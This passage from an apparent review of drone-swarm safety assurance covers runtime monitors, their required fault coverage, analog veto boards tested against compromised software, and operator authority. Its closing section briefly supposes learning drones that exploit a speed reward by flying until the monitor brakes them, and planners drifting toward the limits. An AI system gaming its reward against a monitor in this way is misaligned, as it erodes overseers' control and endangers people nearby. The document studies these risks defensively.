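In the proposed design, the monitor is a separate piece of hardware on each drone. It labels the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and the paper calls these three labels a health vector. Some labels trigger a fixed response. The drone flies under a speed limit if a motor is damaged, lands if satellite positioning is poor, and returns to base if it loses its link to the swarm.

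The drone also broadcasts its health vector so that the others can plan around the fault. A drone with a weak motor might become a radio relay while its neighbours search its area. The planning software is still untrusted, and the monitor checks its commands.

The design gives the monitor 100 milliseconds to detect a motor fault and respond, before the drone tilts more than 30° and may be beyond recovery. With the paper's example values, the fault makes the drone roll with an acceleration of 120 radians per second squared, so it reaches 30° (0.52 radians) after √(2 × 0.52/120) ≈ 0.093 seconds. Giacomossi and colleagues give a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and take this as support for the 100-millisecond target, but in their own example a monitor that used the full 100 milliseconds would be about 7 milliseconds late. They leave the exact figure for hardware tests.

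### Why the monitor must catch 99.91% of faults

Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor detects and handles. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate how much coverage is needed with a Markov model, in which a drone moves at fixed average rates between three states: normal flight, degraded but controlled flight, and an uncontrolled crash. A fault the monitor catches leads to degraded flight, and one it misses leads to a crash.

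The reasoning is easier to follow over 10 million flight hours, in which the target allows fewer than one uncontrolled crash:

- The flight computer fails once every 10,000 hours, which makes 1,000 faults.
- Undetected failures of the monitor itself, once every 100 million hours, account for 0.1 crashes.
- That leaves fewer than 0.9 crashes for faults the monitor misses, so it has to catch more than 999.1 of the 1,000.

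As an equation, with *C* for coverage, this is

10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷, so *C* > 0.9991

A monitor with 99% coverage would miss 10 of the 1,000 faults and exceed the target tenfold. If the flight computer failed only once every 100,000 hours, there would be 100 faults, and 99.1% coverage would be enough.

The calculation leaves out drones that have a second failure on the way home. The paper puts the chance of this at 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and says it is below the target of 10⁻⁷, but it is 170 times higher. The omission is still harmless because only drones that have already had one failure can have a second. For every 1,000 first failures, second failures add only about 0.017 crashes.

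Failures with a shared cause are a more serious problem, because the model assumes that the monitor fails independently of the mission computer. If one of the 1,000 faults is a power failure that also disables the monitor, the drone crashes and misses its safety target even if the monitor catches the other 999. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that shared power or clock lines could make the monitor and mission computer fail together.

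The result comes from a model with assumed failure rates, and nobody has built or flown the design. By the rule of three, engineers would need to inject about 3,300 realistic faults without a miss to show the necessary coverage with 95% confidence. Showing the crash rate directly would take 30 million flight hours without an uncontrolled crash, or about 34 years with 100 drones flying day and night.

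The number is also for a single drone. A swarm of 100 accumulates 100 flight hours every hour, so at the target rate it would have an uncontrolled crash about every 100,000 hours in the air. The argument is weakest for collisions between drones, the hazard most specific to a swarm. The target for these is 100 times stricter, but the paper gives only a diagram of the failures that would have to coincide. Both the planner and the software that reacts to nearby obstacles would have to fail, but the design runs them on the same mission computer, so one fault could disable both.

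### Guarded Swarms and a check outside software

An attacker who takes over a drone's software may also be able to switch off a monitor that runs as software. The Guarded Swarms design puts the last check in analog circuits, which compare electrical signals and have no code to rewrite. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested the design in a simulation where two drones and a ground vehicle respond to an intruding drone on a coast. The coordination software can create a mission only with a supervisor's authorisation. A safety board on each vehicle can then block a movement if the vehicle is too close to an obstacle, tilted too far or low on battery.

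In one test, a compromised program flew a drone towards a building and ignored the board's vetoes. The test compared two designs with the same board and the same limits. The first relied on the program to obey the vetoes, and the drone hit the building at almost 5 metres per second in all 10 runs. In the second, a separate gate between the program and the autopilot enforced the vetoes, and the drone stopped about 6 metres short of the building in all 10 runs.

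The researchers also fed the software readings of an intruder that didn't exist, and it declared a threat in all 20 runs. A mission followed in the 10 runs where the supervisor authorised one and in none of the 10 where it refused. But the supervisor was a script, and a person looking at the same false readings might well approve the mission.

That person would also have little time to decide. Authorisations given 10 seconds after the software confirmed the threat always produced a mission, but those given after 20 seconds never did, because the evidence expired after about 18.5 seconds. Rejecting old evidence is sensible, but the time limit should allow for how long a careful decision takes.

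The tests also exposed faults in the board. It grounded a healthy vehicle when its clock stopped at zero. When the clock froze at a plausible time, the board kept relying on sensors that had stopped sending data. In an early version of the system, two drones collided even though their boards were working. The software kept assigning the interception to whichever drone was nearest, so both ended up heading for the same point. Each board's proximity sensor detected obstacles only straight ahead, but the drones approached each other from above and below. The researchers fixed the assignment rule, but a real board would also need to sense obstacles in every direction.

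Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't show the design's main advantage. The "analog" boards were programs on the same computer as everything else, so only hardware tests can show whether real circuits would survive an attack on the software. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 28%.

### Finding hazards in teamwork

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, looked at real operators, on a five-day certification course run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Their method, STPA-Coordination, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. It has four steps:

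1. Define the losses to prevent and the coordination hazards that could cause them.
2. Map who gives orders and feedback to whom, including the drones.
3. Look for unsafe orders by going through nine elements of coordination, such as authority, communication and predictability.
4. Describe how each could lead to a loss, and derive rules for design and training.

For example, an operator sees that drone 2's battery is low and orders it home. Just afterwards, the mission operator tells it to follow a vehicle. Both orders are reasonable, but if the drone always obeys the latest one, the mission operator has unknowingly cancelled its return. The analysis might lead to a rule that the software rejects new tasks for a drone with a low battery and shows both operators the reason.

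On the course, operators handled up to three drones, taking turns assigning missions and looking after the aircraft. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Alerts such as "new detection" could pile up until operators missed something. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues recommend showing task status and authority more clearly on the screen.

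These problems appeared with only three drones, so they deserve attention in larger swarms. But the observations come largely from two sessions on one day in February 2024, one of which ended early because of wind. The paper claims that the resulting changes improved coordination, but it gives no error counts or before-and-after comparison to support this. The study is useful for finding hazards but can't show how often they occur.

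### Where the operator belongs in the argument

One option is to count the operator as a safeguard with a success rate. If operators could save nine out of ten drones after the Mälardalen monitor missed a fault, the monitor could miss almost nine faults in 1,000 instead of 0.9. The required coverage would fall from 0.9991 to 0.991, so the company could buy a cheaper monitor.

A company couldn't justify taking credit for the operator's response to a motor fault, because nobody can respond in a tenth of a second. The operator would also learn about the drone's health from the same monitor, so a fault it missed might never appear on the screen. The company could reasonably take credit for an operator who recalls the swarm before a storm, but only if it had measured in drills how often operators do so in time. Even the DARPA researchers didn't measure how many errors their commanders caught.

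The operator can instead be the authority who sets the limits. In the cloakroom, a person chooses the number of robots and their top speed, and in Guarded Swarms a supervisor authorises each mission. This argument doesn't depend on the operator reacting quickly. It requires evidence that the swarm can't exceed the limits or act without permission, which engineers can test repeatedly. It also requires evidence that the person understands what they are approving, which is harder to test.

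The operator also has to keep authority over the swarm when the link between them fails. In the Mälardalen design, a swarm that loses contact with its ground station replans and carries on, and a drone returns to base only if it loses contact with the other drones. That may be right for finding a missing person quickly, but if the safety case includes the claim that an operator stays in charge, it should also include a limit on how long the swarm may continue without one.

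Finally, the operator can be a hazard. The order that sent eight drones to one point was a deliberate test, but a tired operator could give the same order by mistake. A safety case should therefore include wrong orders as well as motor failures, and the monitor should check for both. But a monitor that can refuse a bad order can also refuse a good one. If a helicopter appears, for example, an operator may need the drones to land at once, outside their permitted area. Designers should decide beforehand which limits an operator can override, such as a geographic boundary, and which they can't, such as the minimum distance between drones.

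### If the swarm keeps learning

AERoS doesn't yet cover robots that learn. If drones learn after approval, their behaviour may no longer match the verification results. Engineers could repeat the last three stages before each monthly release, but not every time two drones exchanged models in the air.

Runtime assurance handles learning better because the monitor does not depend on the complex controller. The safety claim becomes that each drone stays within set limits whatever the swarm learns, rather than that the swarm behaves safely. This holds only if learning cannot alter the monitor, the limits or the backup.

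Even then, the accident rate can rise. Suppose the monitor catches 99.91% of unsafe commands, and the planner issues one every 1,000 flight hours. About nine get through in 10 million hours. If the planner learns to fly closer to the limits and issues an unsafe command every 10 hours, about 900 get through, even though the monitor still catches 99.91%.

Drones rewarded for speed might also learn to fly fast until the monitor brakes them. This could be harmless for one drone, but 50 drones braking in the same corridor could block it.

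The rate at which the monitor steps in would give an early warning. The safety case could state an approved rate, and the company could restore the last approved software if the rate doubled. But the rate includes only the commands the monitor caught, so engineers would also have to check flight recordings for those it missed.
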